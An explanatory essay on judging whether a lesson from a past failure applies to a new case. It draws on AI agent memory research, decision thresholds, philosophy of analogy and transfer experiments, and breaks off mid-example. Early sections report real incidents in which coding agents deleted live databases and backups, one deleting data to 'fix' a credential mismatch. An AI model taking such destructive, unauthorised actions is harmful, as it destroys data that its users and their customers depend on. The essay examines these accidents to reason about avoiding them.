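# Deciding whether a past lesson applies to a new situation

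## What does it mean for a past lesson to apply?

Reasoning from past cases means deciding what to do by comparing the present situation with an earlier one. Judges reason this way from precedents, and doctors from patients they have treated. In the last few years, AI agents have begun to do it too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. When a task goes wrong, many agents write a note about what to do differently and read it again in later tasks.

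A lesson is advice drawn from an earlier failure and kept for later use. It can take the form of a note, a stored record or a change in the model itself. The past case is the situation the lesson came from, including its facts, the action taken and the outcome. The current case is the new situation, in which someone must decide whether the lesson applies.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a software company keeps its customers' records in a live database and has a "staging" database, a disposable copy that engineers use to test changes. Because of an old configuration mistake, the database labelled "staging" is actually the live one. An agent told to free up disk space runs a cleanup script on it and deletes the customer records. It then saves a note that says, "never run the cleanup script on staging".

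In case A, months later, the engineers have fixed the mix-up and confirmed that the staging database is now separate from the live one. The staging database is full, and the agent's task is to run the same script on it. The note matches the task almost word for word, but if the agent follows it, the disk stays full for no reason. This would be a false analogy, which means applying a lesson to a case that lacks what caused the past failure.

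In case B, the agent is trying to cut storage costs. It is about to set an expiry rule on a storage bucket (a container for files on a cloud service) labelled "test". The rule would automatically delete files once they reach a certain age, but live services read from that bucket. The task involves no script or database, and the word "staging" never appears, so the agent may well ignore the note. That would be a missed analogy, which means failing to apply a lesson to a new case that contains the cause of the past failure.

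A past lesson applies to a new situation if the cause from the past case is present again. In both the past case and case B, the cause was that the agent relied on a label to delete something live customers depended on. Case A shares all the surface details of the past case but lacks that cause. How to justify singling out that feature as the one that matters is a separate and hard question. Mark Twain illustrated the first of the two errors, applying a lesson where the cause is absent, in an epigraph to *Following the Equator* (1897). A cat that has sat on a hot stove-lid will never sit on a hot one again, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one anymore."

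Real agents have had accidents much like the invented one. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the data to "fix" it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The company recovered the data after an outage of more than 30 hours.

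A second accident is closer to the example. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to the live database of a personal web project. The agent ran a command that needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool wipes before use, and specified the live database as the shadow. The reset affected all 22 tables, and backups restored only part of the contents. Suppose the agent had then noted "never run this command". Like the note about staging, this one would have ruled out harmless uses of the command, where the shadow really is a scratch copy, and missed the many other commands that wipe whatever database an agent points them at.

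### Four steps at which things go wrong

Researchers have built case-based reasoning systems, which reuse old cases, since the 1980s. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) describes the standard cycle: retrieve relevant cases, reuse them, revise the proposed solution, and retain the result. In the paper's formal version, retrieval returns every stored case whose similarity to the new problem reaches a set threshold, and the language model then adapts those cases. The cycle has no separate step for testing whether an old case fits. It relies on the similarity score instead, which is awkward because case A would score high and case B low.

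For lessons from failure it is more useful to separate writing the lesson, retrieving it, judging whether it fits, and adapting it.

The staging note was flawed when it was written. It is too broad because it forbids the script on every staging database, including the safe ones, and too narrow because it covers only that script. It lacks an applicability condition, a statement of what must be true for the lesson to hold. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that broad, underspecified lessons do more damage to an agent's other work than specific ones. But not every added detail helps. Adding the script's version number, for example, would make the note more specific without improving it.

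Retrieval means recalling the lesson, or fetching it from a store, before judging whether it applies. A search by wording would find the staging note in case A and probably miss it in case B. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a study of stored corrections, tests agents on both kinds of case. Its "look-alike" tasks resemble the original situation but change the condition that made the correction right, while its "new surface" tasks show the same error in a different form.

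Agents most easily skip the step of judging whether a past lesson applies. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), existing methods generally pass the selected experience to the part of the system that acts without explicitly testing whether the experience's assumptions still hold. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes the result in coding agents, which tend to follow a memory as if it were the solution instead of checking whether it fits the current task.

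After an agent recalls the staging note in case B and sees the resemblance, it still has to adapt advice about a script to an expiry rule. One way is to replace the fixed detail with a blank that the agent must fill in each time. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) documents this repair in a puzzle game where the direction of a control flips between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the direction became a parameter supplied at run time. The same change would turn the staging note into "before deleting anything in X, find out which live services use X". That version permits the cleanup in case A and stops the expiry rule in case B.

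The same visible mistake can result from a failure at any of the four steps. If the agent in case B wipes the bucket, it may never have saved a note, the search may not have returned one, or the agent may have read the note and dismissed it as being about databases. A better search engine would help only with the second of these failures.

### Where agents keep their lessons

Current agents keep lessons in several places, and the place affects which step is weakest. The simplest place is the conversation itself, where the model can still read the record of the failure. To keep lessons longer, developers often use memory or instruction files. *Memorix* (2026) describes files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which are stored in a code repository and inserted in full by the agent's software before work starts. The agent doesn't need to search for a lesson in such a file, but it receives the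 lesson in every task, whether or not it fits. However, a rule file in a subdirectory takes effect only when the agent opens files in that directory, so the agent would not see a staging note stored with the database scripts while editing storage settings elsewhere.

A larger collection of notes needs retrieval. In *Experience Rot* (2026), one version of the agent receives the three entries that best match the current request. Other versions keep their experience in the conversation, in a memory file or as a skill, which is a stored procedure, often a script. In all four designs, the agent lost much of the benefit of valid experience when its experience was out of date. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), an agent that meets a familiar problem fetches the matching skill and runs it directly, bypassing slower reasoning. This saves time, but the agent would normally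 judge whether the skill fits during that slower reasoning.

Finally, training can put a lesson into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that memory inside the model is harder to inspect and edit. An engineer can open a file and add "unless it is confirmed to be separate" to the staging note, but can't do the same to a tendency spread across billions of weights. A lesson that helps in one setting also may not help in another. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from other environments raised success on software repairs but lowered it on tasks in everyday apps.

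### When to heed a doubtful lesson

The agent often can't be sure whether the old cause is present, but it can still choose sensibly if it has rough estimates of three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the cause is present, *L* the loss that heeding the lesson prevents if it is, and *C* the loss from needless caution, such as a cleanup left undone.

| | Old cause present | Old cause absent |
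|---|---|---|
| Heed the lesson | No error | False analogy, costs *C* |
| Ignore the lesson | Missed analogy, costs *L* | No error |

Heeding the lesson has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and ignoring it has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Heeding is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Doctors have used this rule for decades to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the formula above.

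Suppose losing the customer records does 1000 units of harm and skipping a cleanup does 10. The threshold for heeding the note is then 10/1010, just under 1%. If the agent assigns a 5% probability to the staging database being live, the expected harm is 50 from ignoring the note and 9.5 from heeding it. The agent should therefore heed the note, even though it is 95% confident that the note doesn't apply.

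This looks odd only if the two kinds of error count equally. Over a hundred such occasions, an agent that always goes with the likelier answer runs the script every time. It is right 95 times, but its five errors produce a total loss of 5000. An agent that always follows the note is wrong 95 times, with a total loss of 950. Counting only mistakes would favor the first agent, despite its larger loss.

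Evolutionary biologists call this asymmetry the smoke detector principle. In an example from *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing from a noise and 10,000 by failing to flee from a lion, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. (Nesse divides 100 by 10,000. The formula above gives the same result, because *L* is the 9,900 calories that fleeing saves after subtracting the 100 used to flee.) An animal that flees from noises at that threshold will flee unnecessarily 99 times in 100 and still be behaving correctly.

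Following a lesson needlessly can also be worse than ignoring one that applies. If ignoring a lesson risks only a failed test run that takes 5 units of effort to repeat, and following it takes 50 units of manual work, the lesson is worth following only when the probability that it applies is above 50/55, or about 91%, so most doubtful lessons of this kind are better ignored.

### When to check first

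In practice, the agent can also check whether the lesson applies. A perfect check prevents both errors but carries its own loss, *k*. It is worth making if *k* is below both *p* × *L*, the expected loss from ignoring the lesson, and (1 − *p*) × *C*, the expected loss from following it. In the staging example these are 50 and 9.5, so the agent should check which database it is dealing with if *k* is below 9.5. If *k* is 2 for looking up the connections, the total loss over a hundred occasions is 200, compared with 950 if the agent always follows the lesson.

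For a fixed *k*, checking is best when the probability is between *k*/*L* and 1 − *k*/*C*. With *k* = 2, that range is 0.2% to 80%. Below it the agent should just run the script, and above it the agent should follow the note without checking. Pauker and Kassirer derived similar limits for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), calling them the "testing" and "test-treatment" thresholds. Their limits also account for tests that are unreliable or carry risks.

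A check can be useless even if it is usually right and takes no time or effort to run. Suppose it recognises a live database four times in five and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers *p* from 5% to about 1.04%, which is still above the threshold of 0.99%, so the agent should obey the note whatever the result.

All these calculations simplify by assuming that heeding the lesson prevents the whole loss, that the agent must either follow the lesson unchanged or ignore it, and that the agent's estimate of *p* is sound, which is a large assumption for a language model. They also treat a unit of harm and a unit of wasted effort as equally bad. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for people who value the two differently, and a company that would not survive losing its records should use one.

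The same paper shows that the classic formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the outcome is then counted twice, in both the probability and the loss. For the agent, *p* therefore has to be the probability that the database is live, not the probability that customers lose data. The chance that backups would restore the data belongs in *L*.

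Another simplification is that the decision comes up only once. In reality, an agent that draws a false analogy tends to repeat it, because an agent that never runs the script on staging never discovers that staging is safe. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) calls this the hot stove effect, in which learners that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that such learners keep trying the options they think are good, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

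Checking whether a lesson applies is worth more when the situation recurs. If the cleanup is due every night and the database stays the same, obeying the note has an expected loss of 9.5 a night. By the sixth night the total is 57, more than the 50 that the agent would risk by running the script once to find out. That doesn't justify gambling with customer records, but a check that permanently settles whether the note applies is now worth up to 50, compared with 9.5 for a single night.

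## What makes two situations similar in the way that matters?

The verdicts on cases A and B rested only on whether live services depended on the data the agent was about to delete. Choosing that feature needs a defence, because any two situations are alike in countless respects. The past case and case A both involve a database called "staging", and the past case and case B both involve data that customers need.

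Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) shows that if similarity is a count of shared properties, and belonging to any class of things, however odd, counts as a property, then everything is equally similar to everything else. In a world of three things, any two share exactly two properties: belonging to the pair and belonging to the trio. In a world of *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 properties, so with ten things every pair has 256 properties in common.

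Most of those classes are silly, and counting only the important properties would seem to rule them out, but Goodman argues that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the colour and shape of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their destination. Similarly, if three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid and water with red dye, the two colourless liquids look most alike, but the similarity that matters to a thirsty person is between the two glasses of water.

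Similarity to the past doesn't determine a prediction either. Data points on a straight line also lie on endlessly many curves, so whatever the next point is, it will fit one of them and resemble the past in some way. An agent that resolves not to repeat a mistake therefore still has to decide what would count as repeating it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had made a similar complaint about the maxim "treat like cases alike" in 1961, calling it an "empty form" until someone settles which resemblances are relevant. McMahon and Bonneau (2017), in *Analogical Reasoning*, quote Hart and illustrate the point with steak. A filet mignon and a New York strip both come from a cow, so someone who enjoys the filet can expect to enjoy the strip. But if the filet was pink inside, the strip won't necessarily be, because the colour came from ordering the filet rare. Both inferences start from the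 same similarity and differ only in what they predict, so whether a feature is relevant depends on the outcome being predicted.

Goodman still grants that similarity is clear enough once the context fixes the respect in which things are compared, but he adds that the word "similar" then contributes nothing. Saying that two data stores are alike in that live services read from both just means that live services read from both. So a note to "be careful in similar situations" contains no advice until its author names the feature. Logicians face the same problem. In *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, Walton (2010) discusses a form of argument from analogy with a separate premise that the similarity is "relevant", and points out that someone must first explain what "relevant" means. Researchers in psychology, philosophy, logic and statistics have each proposed an answer.

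### Matching relations instead of objects

*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) sets out the psychological answer, structure-mapping theory, as a few rules about the form of a description. An attribute describes one thing, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more things, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve around it". To interpret an analogy, people pair up the objects, discard the attributes, and try to keep the relations. When they can't keep every relation, they prefer those that belong to a connected system, which Gentner calls the systematicity principle.

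When people compare an atom to the solar system, they match the nucleus to the sun and an electron to a planet, but they don't infer that the nucleus is yellow. They do infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, because mass is part of the system of forces and motions that explains the orbit. "The sun is hotter than the planet" has the same form as "the sun is more massive than the planet", but it doesn't carry over because the difference in temperature isn't part of that system.

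The theory handles case B well. The bucket corresponds to the database, and the expiry rule corresponds to the script. In both cases, something deletes data, live services depend on that data, and these two facts together cause the loss. The names and the storage technology are attributes, so they don't affect the match.

Case A is more awkward for structure-mapping. The script still deletes the contents of the database, and most of the other relations also hold, but live services no longer depend on the data. When the new case lacks a piece of the old one, structure-mapping holds that people carry it over as a "candidate inference". Here they would infer that live services depend on the staging database and that customers will lose their records. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds an evaluation step, which rules out inferences that contradict what is already known about the new case. The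 engineers' confirmation contradicts this inference, so the agent should reject the analogy. But the agent reaches that conclusion by checking a fact, and would have reached the wrong one from the match alone. Gentner had already separated matching from evaluation in 1983, with mapping rules that used only the form of a description and left its plausibility to be judged later.

A closer structural match can be a worse guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of arguing that simple organisms might live on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica, while ancient Mars was warmer, so the analogy with present-day Mars is more systematic. But cold works against life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. The same can happen in the staging example. If a partial backup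 had saved some of the records in the past case, a new case with the same backup would match it more fully than one without, but the company without a backup stands to lose more.

The result also depends on the description of the past case. If the agent recorded only that "the script wiped staging", the description omits the relation between live services and the database, so the agent has nothing to match against case B. Structure-mapping is a good way to find candidate cases across different surroundings, though without prompting, people mostly recall cases that share surface features. To judge a candidate, the agent needs to know how each shared relation affects the outcome.

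### Starting from what produced the outcome

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse made that requirement central to her 1966 account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she pictured an analogy as a table with a column for each case. "Horizontal" relations are the likenesses between the columns. "Vertical" relations connect the facts within a column, above all as causes and effects. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have inhabitants, since like the earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. His argument is strong horizontally but weak vertically, because he had no account of how having a moon, for example, leads to life.

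Hesse held that an analogy is acceptable only if the shared features are causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred. The new case must also not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the familiar one. For example, physicists had modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

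The causal requirement is too strict as it stands, because a guess based on similarity can be reasonable even when no causal link is known. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so Franklin guessed that it would attract lightning too and proposed an experiment. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal, only that they went together.

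Paul Bartha's 2010 "articulation model" loosens the requirement. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the old case, but the connection can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference in a feature the connection relies on.

In the staging accident, the agent should first work out why the customers lost their records. Case B has every condition that caused the loss, but Case A lacks one, so the analogy fails for Case A no matter how many other similarities it has.

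An agent that never looks for differences will never have a "known" critical difference to consider. One that hasn't read the engineers' confirmation, for example, knows of no critical difference between case A and the accident. It also isn't always obvious which differences are critical. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, an article in the journal *Dialogue*, objects that Bartha's criteria still rest on ambiguous terms such as "essential" and "critical". Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general criteria could work, since in Norton's view each good analogy rests on some particular fact about the subject. Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit part, and the inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Bartha (2020) concedes that there is no universal formal scheme for reasoning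 by analogy. Bartha's two conditions are better read as questions for an agent to ask than as a procedure for deciding whether a lesson applies.

An analogy that meets these conditions makes a hypothesis worth investigating but doesn't show how probable it is. That may be enough for an agent that is unsure of a lesson and can easily check it.

### Knowing what determines what

Sometimes one past case can prove a conclusion about a new one. Davies and Russell worked out what an agent would have to know to draw such a conclusion in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). In their example, Bob and John own cars of the same make, model, engine, year and condition. If John's car is worth $3,500, Bob's is too, but if John's car is red, Bob's may be any colour. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the first is sound.

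The explanation is that these features determine a car's value but not its colour. If *P* stands for having the features and *Q* for the conclusion, the simplest form of such a "determination rule" is

(every *x* with *P* has *Q*) or (no *x* with *P* has *Q*).

An agent can know this without knowing which half is true. Suppose a past case has both *P* and *Q*. It is a counterexample to the right-hand half, so the left-hand half must be true, and every case with *P* has *Q*. If the new case has *P*, it has *Q* as well. This is a valid deduction from a single case. For quantities with many possible values, such as prices, the rule becomes

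if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*),

where *F* is the list of determining features and *G* is the outcome.

Davies and Russell also reversed the order of the search. Their program first finds a rule about which features determine the answer, then looks for a case that agrees on those features, instead of starting with the most similar case and working out what follows from it. To find the native language of Jack, a six-foot British man, it ignores Giuseppe, a six-foot Italian man, and uses Jill, a shorter British woman, because nationality determines native language (with an exception for the Swiss). A search like this would pass over the word "staging" and find the accident from case B.

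Suppose that three facts determine whether customers lose data: whether an action deletes a store's contents, whether live services need those contents, and whether a backup can restore them in time. In the past accident, the action deleted contents that live services needed, no backup could restore them in time, and customers lost data. If all three facts are the same in case B, customers will lose data again.

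The rule covers only cases that agree on every listed feature, so it doesn't apply to case A, where the second answer is different. This doesn't show that case A is safe. The agent needs other support for that conclusion, such as a past case in which it wiped a disposable copy and nobody lost anything.

The approach is limited because complete rules of this kind are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drug tests on animals, which researchers run because they don't know every attribute that might affect the result. It argues that establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Davies's *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) offers a statistical counterpart, "uniformity", for features that only partly determine an outcome. The agent's conclusions are then no longer certain, but they rest on the kind of knowledge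 it is likely to have.

### Carrying an effect to a new setting

Statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a result from one population holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability. Their method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They then add markers, written *S*, that point at the mechanisms that may differ between the two populations. Leaving out a marker is a strong assumption, because it means treating that mechanism as the same in both. For example, if no *S* points at the outcome, the researcher is assuming that people of the same age respond to a treatment in the same way in both populations.

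Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, the formula is

*P\**(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P\**(*z*), summed over the age groups *z*.

Here *y* is recovery and *z* is an age group. The expression do(*x*) means that the researchers give the treatment instead of observing who takes it, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula weights each age group's recovery rate in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

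Suppose 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover under treatment. If three-quarters of the patients in Los Angeles are younger, the overall recovery rate there is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If half of the patients in New York are younger, the predicted rate there is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The recovery rate for each age group carries over from Los Angeles to New York, but the overall rate doesn't.

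Not every visible difference calls for reweighting. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) varies the example so that *z* is language skill, which is correlated with age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. Suppose the numbers stay the same, with good readers in place of the young and poor readers in place of the old. Suppose also that the cities have the same mix of ages and that New York has more poor readers only because of its schools. The correct prediction is then 70%, and reweighting would wrongly give 60%. Because the figures are the same in both versions of the example, telling them apart requires knowing where the difference between the cities comes from.

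In the staging accident, *z* is whether a database is live or disposable. Suppose 20% of the company's databases labelled "staging" were live at the time of the accident, and the engineers' repairs have cut this to 0.5%. If the script destroys customer records in 90% of its runs on live databases and in none of its runs on disposable ones, the risk of running it on a randomly chosen "staging" database has fallen from 18% to 0.45%. The agent's lesson about the script still holds, but its lesson about the label is out of date. The new weight of 0.5% is also the probability *p* that an agent needs when deciding whether to heed a doubtful lesson.

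In case B, the agent can ignore the change of name from "staging" to "test" because the name doesn't affect how the deletion causes the loss. The change from a script to an expiry rule matters because the rule deletes only files past a certain age. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply, and the agent has to find out whether live services read the older files.

This is the most exact of the four answers, but also the most demanding, because someone has to draw the diagram correctly and know where the differences between the situations enter it. The method also carries over effects that researchers have measured in experiments, whereas an agent that has just had an accident has only one data point.

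### Is the past case still needed?

All these accounts require some knowledge of what leads to what, and one objection is that this knowledge makes the past case unnecessary. An agent that knows why deleting live data is harmful can see the danger in case B without remembering any accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same problem in Aristotle's analysis of arguments from example. Once someone accepts that war against neighbours is evil, the earlier war that suggested this adds nothing to the argument. Davies and Russell call this the non-redundancy problem and say that any justification of an analogy must solve it.

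The objection is correct when the causal knowledge is complete, and the agent might then as well keep the rule and discard the case. But that knowledge is usually incomplete. For example, a cleanup script might have an option for how many days of files to keep, and nobody remembers whether zero means "keep nothing" or "no limit". The agent knows that the answer depends on the script's version, but not what zero means in version 2. One accident with version 2 shows what it means for every later use of that version. The version number is therefore essential to a note about this accident, though it would have been useless in the staging note. Similarly, the causal diagram shows which figures to carry from the Los Angeles trial to New York, but only the trial can supply them.

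Cases are also evidence about causes that nobody has worked out yet. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. He could make this guess without knowing how morphine works, because the shared tail reaction was a sign that the two drugs' effects had some cause in common.

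The staging accident is evidence of this kind, and a rough calculation shows how much a single case can matter. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that its company is careful, with one label in a thousand wrong, and a 5% chance that it is careless, with one in ten wrong. The chance that a given label is wrong is then about 0.6%. If the agent finds a wrong label on a database it had no special reason to suspect, the probability that the company is careless rises to 84%, and the chance that the next label is wrong rises to about 8.4%. Given the losses assumed earlier, the agent should be cautious when that chance exceeds a threshold of just under 1%. The general rule about deleting live data hasn't changed, but after the accident it is no longer reasonable to trust a label, whether it marks a database as "staging" or a bucket as "test".

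A past case can be useful even when it is logically redundant. Davies and Russell observe that a redundant case would only point to a conclusion the reasoner could verify independently, but an agent in the middle of a long task may need that pointer. The agent at PocketOS deleted a live database, even though any current language model can explain why doing so is dangerous.

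## Why do people miss lessons that apply and use lessons that do not?

People also fail to use what they know, and since the late 1970s psychologists have measured how often. Much of this research uses the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker described in a 1935 book. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so their effects add up only where they meet.

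### Remembering a story without using it

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same solution in a different setting. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force on any of the roads would set off mines, so the general sends small groups down many roads to reach the fortress together.

About 10% of people solve the radiation problem unaided. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) summarises several experiments in which about 30% solved it after reading the fortress story, and about 75% once an experimenter told them the story might help. The story therefore adds about 65 percentage points when people are told it may help, but only about 20 when they have to think of using it themselves.

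People can remember a story well and still not think to use it. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 27 students memorised three stories, including the fortress story, and wrote them out from memory. After a short break, they tried the radiation problem. Twelve were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one or how. Eleven of those 12 found the solution, compared with 3 of the other 15. The two groups had remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Nearly everyone with the hint worked out how the story applied, so the others probably could have too, but 12 of the 15 said they had never thought of using the stories.

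This means that most of the failure happens before people work out how the story applies. It doesn't quite prove that the failure is one of retrieval, because a hint both prompts people to search their memory and tells them that what they find is relevant. *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer* (Needham and Begg, 1991) points out that without a hint, the story may not come to mind, or it may come to mind without the person seeing its use. The students' reports favour the first explanation, but they were given afterwards and the groups were small.

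A vaguer prompt may not be enough to bring a relevant lesson to mind. In *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, Trench, Rivas and colleagues found that asking problem solvers to search for analogous situations did not help them recall more than they did spontaneously, though it did help people who were trying to explain a phenomenon. Gick and Holyoak's hint was probably stronger because it directed students to three stories they had just memorised.

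Some failures come from the later steps, since about a quarter of people fail even with the hint. Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version of the story in which the general divides the army in the same way, but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. All the students who read a story were told it might help. Of those who read the attack story, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 49% of those who read the parade story and 8% of those who read no story. The parade story gave the general a reason for dividing his army that had no counterpart in the doctor's problem.

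### What brings a past case to mind

Holyoak and Koh tested which similarities help people think of a story. In their story, someone mends the filament inside a sealed light bulb by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. They varied a surface feature, the instrument, which was either a laser or ultrasound. A laser resembles an X-ray more than ultrasound does. They also varied a structural feature, the reason for not using one strong beam. In some versions a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue, and in others no machine was powerful enough to produce one. Each of four groups of 15 or 16 students read one version and then tried the radiation problem.

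| Version of the story | Solved before the hint | Solved in total, including after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, glass would break | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass would break | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the instrument hurt students' performance about as much as changing the reason. After the hint, the instrument made almost no difference (68% for laser and 64% for ultrasound), but the reason still mattered (78% and 54%). Because replacing a laser with ultrasound doesn't affect whether the solution works, it didn't make the story harder to use, but it did make students less likely to think of it.

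Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a new problem shares with a stored memory activates that memory a little, and that the memory comes to mind when the total activation passes a threshold. A case from a distant field shares few features, so it often stays below the threshold. A closer case can come to mind without help. Among students whose psychology class had discussed the radiation problem three to seven days earlier, 81% solved the similar light-bulb problem without a hint, compared with 10% of students from other classes.

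Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, compared what people recall with what they consider a good match. Students read 32 short stories. A week later they read new stories and wrote down any of the originals they were reminded of. In one original, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk offers him some of her feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new story repeated this plot with two countries and their computers. Another kept the bird and the hunter but changed the plot. In that version, the bird trades her feathers for a promise, but the hunter then breaks it and kills her with an arrow bearing those feathers.

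In the second of their four experiments, stories with similar characters but a different plot reminded people of the original 53% of the time, compared with 12% for stories with the same plot but different characters. Other students rated how well they could predict one story from the other on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.2 for pairs with the same plot and 2.7 for pairs with similar characters. Across all 80 pairs, the ratings had almost no correlation with how often people recalled the original (*r* = 0.008). People could recognise a good match when they saw both stories, but they mostly recalled other stories when relying on memory.

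The fourth experiment showed that the students had taken in the plots. When two new stories had the same familiar-looking characters but only one had the original plot, students chose that one 82% of the time. When both new stories had unfamiliar characters, they chose correctly only 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

Gentner and colleagues explain the pattern with a computer model that searches memory in two stages. It first counts the elements each stored story shares with the new one, ignoring how they are connected, and then compares the full structure of only the best few matches. The first stage needs little enough computation to run over a large memory, but it tends to discard a story with a similar plot but different characters.

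Such a search works well when surface and structure go together, as they often do. *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval* (Minervino and Trench, 2022) gives the example of two situations that both involve viruses, hospitals and vaccines, which are probably both pandemics. Similarly, most databases labelled "staging" are disposable. The search fails when the usual link between the label and the facts doesn't hold, as in the staging accident.

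### When the wrong case comes to mind

Surface features can also remind people of a case that doesn't apply. In a 1984 study that Gentner and colleagues summarise, Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. He then gave them test problems with the story line from the right principle, the story line from a wrong one, or an unrelated story line. People did better with the right principle's story line than with an unrelated one, and worse with a wrong principle's. In 1989, Ross found that similar story lines strongly affected whether people thought of an earlier problem, but had little effect on whether they applied its principle correctly.

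Laura Novick's experiments, published in 1988, suggest that expertise helps people reject a wrong case. Both novices and experts in mathematics often first thought of a problem that looked similar but needed a different method. The experts were quicker to reject it. Needham and Begg report that the poorer problem solvers in Novick's study showed negative transfer, meaning they did worse than they would have without the earlier experience, because they used principles from problems that didn't match.

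A person who lacks this knowledge may not notice the mistake even when comparing the two problems directly. Stephen Reed asked people in 1987 how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. They sometimes rated a problem that looked similar but needed a different method as more useful than one that looked different but needed the same method. The good judgement that Gentner and colleagues found may therefore depend on material everyone understands, such as stories about hawks and hunters.

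People can also carry over a bad idea of their own. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to suggest how the general could capture the fortress before they tried the radiation problem. Twenty-four of the 45 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 (42%) then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 (14%). Spreading it over time doesn't solve the doctor's problem, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Some of the students who suggested it may have seen the flaw, though, because the instructions asked for every idea, even ones they later rejected.

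A familiar method can do harm even when nobody mistakes one story for another. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, people measured out a given amount of water with three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

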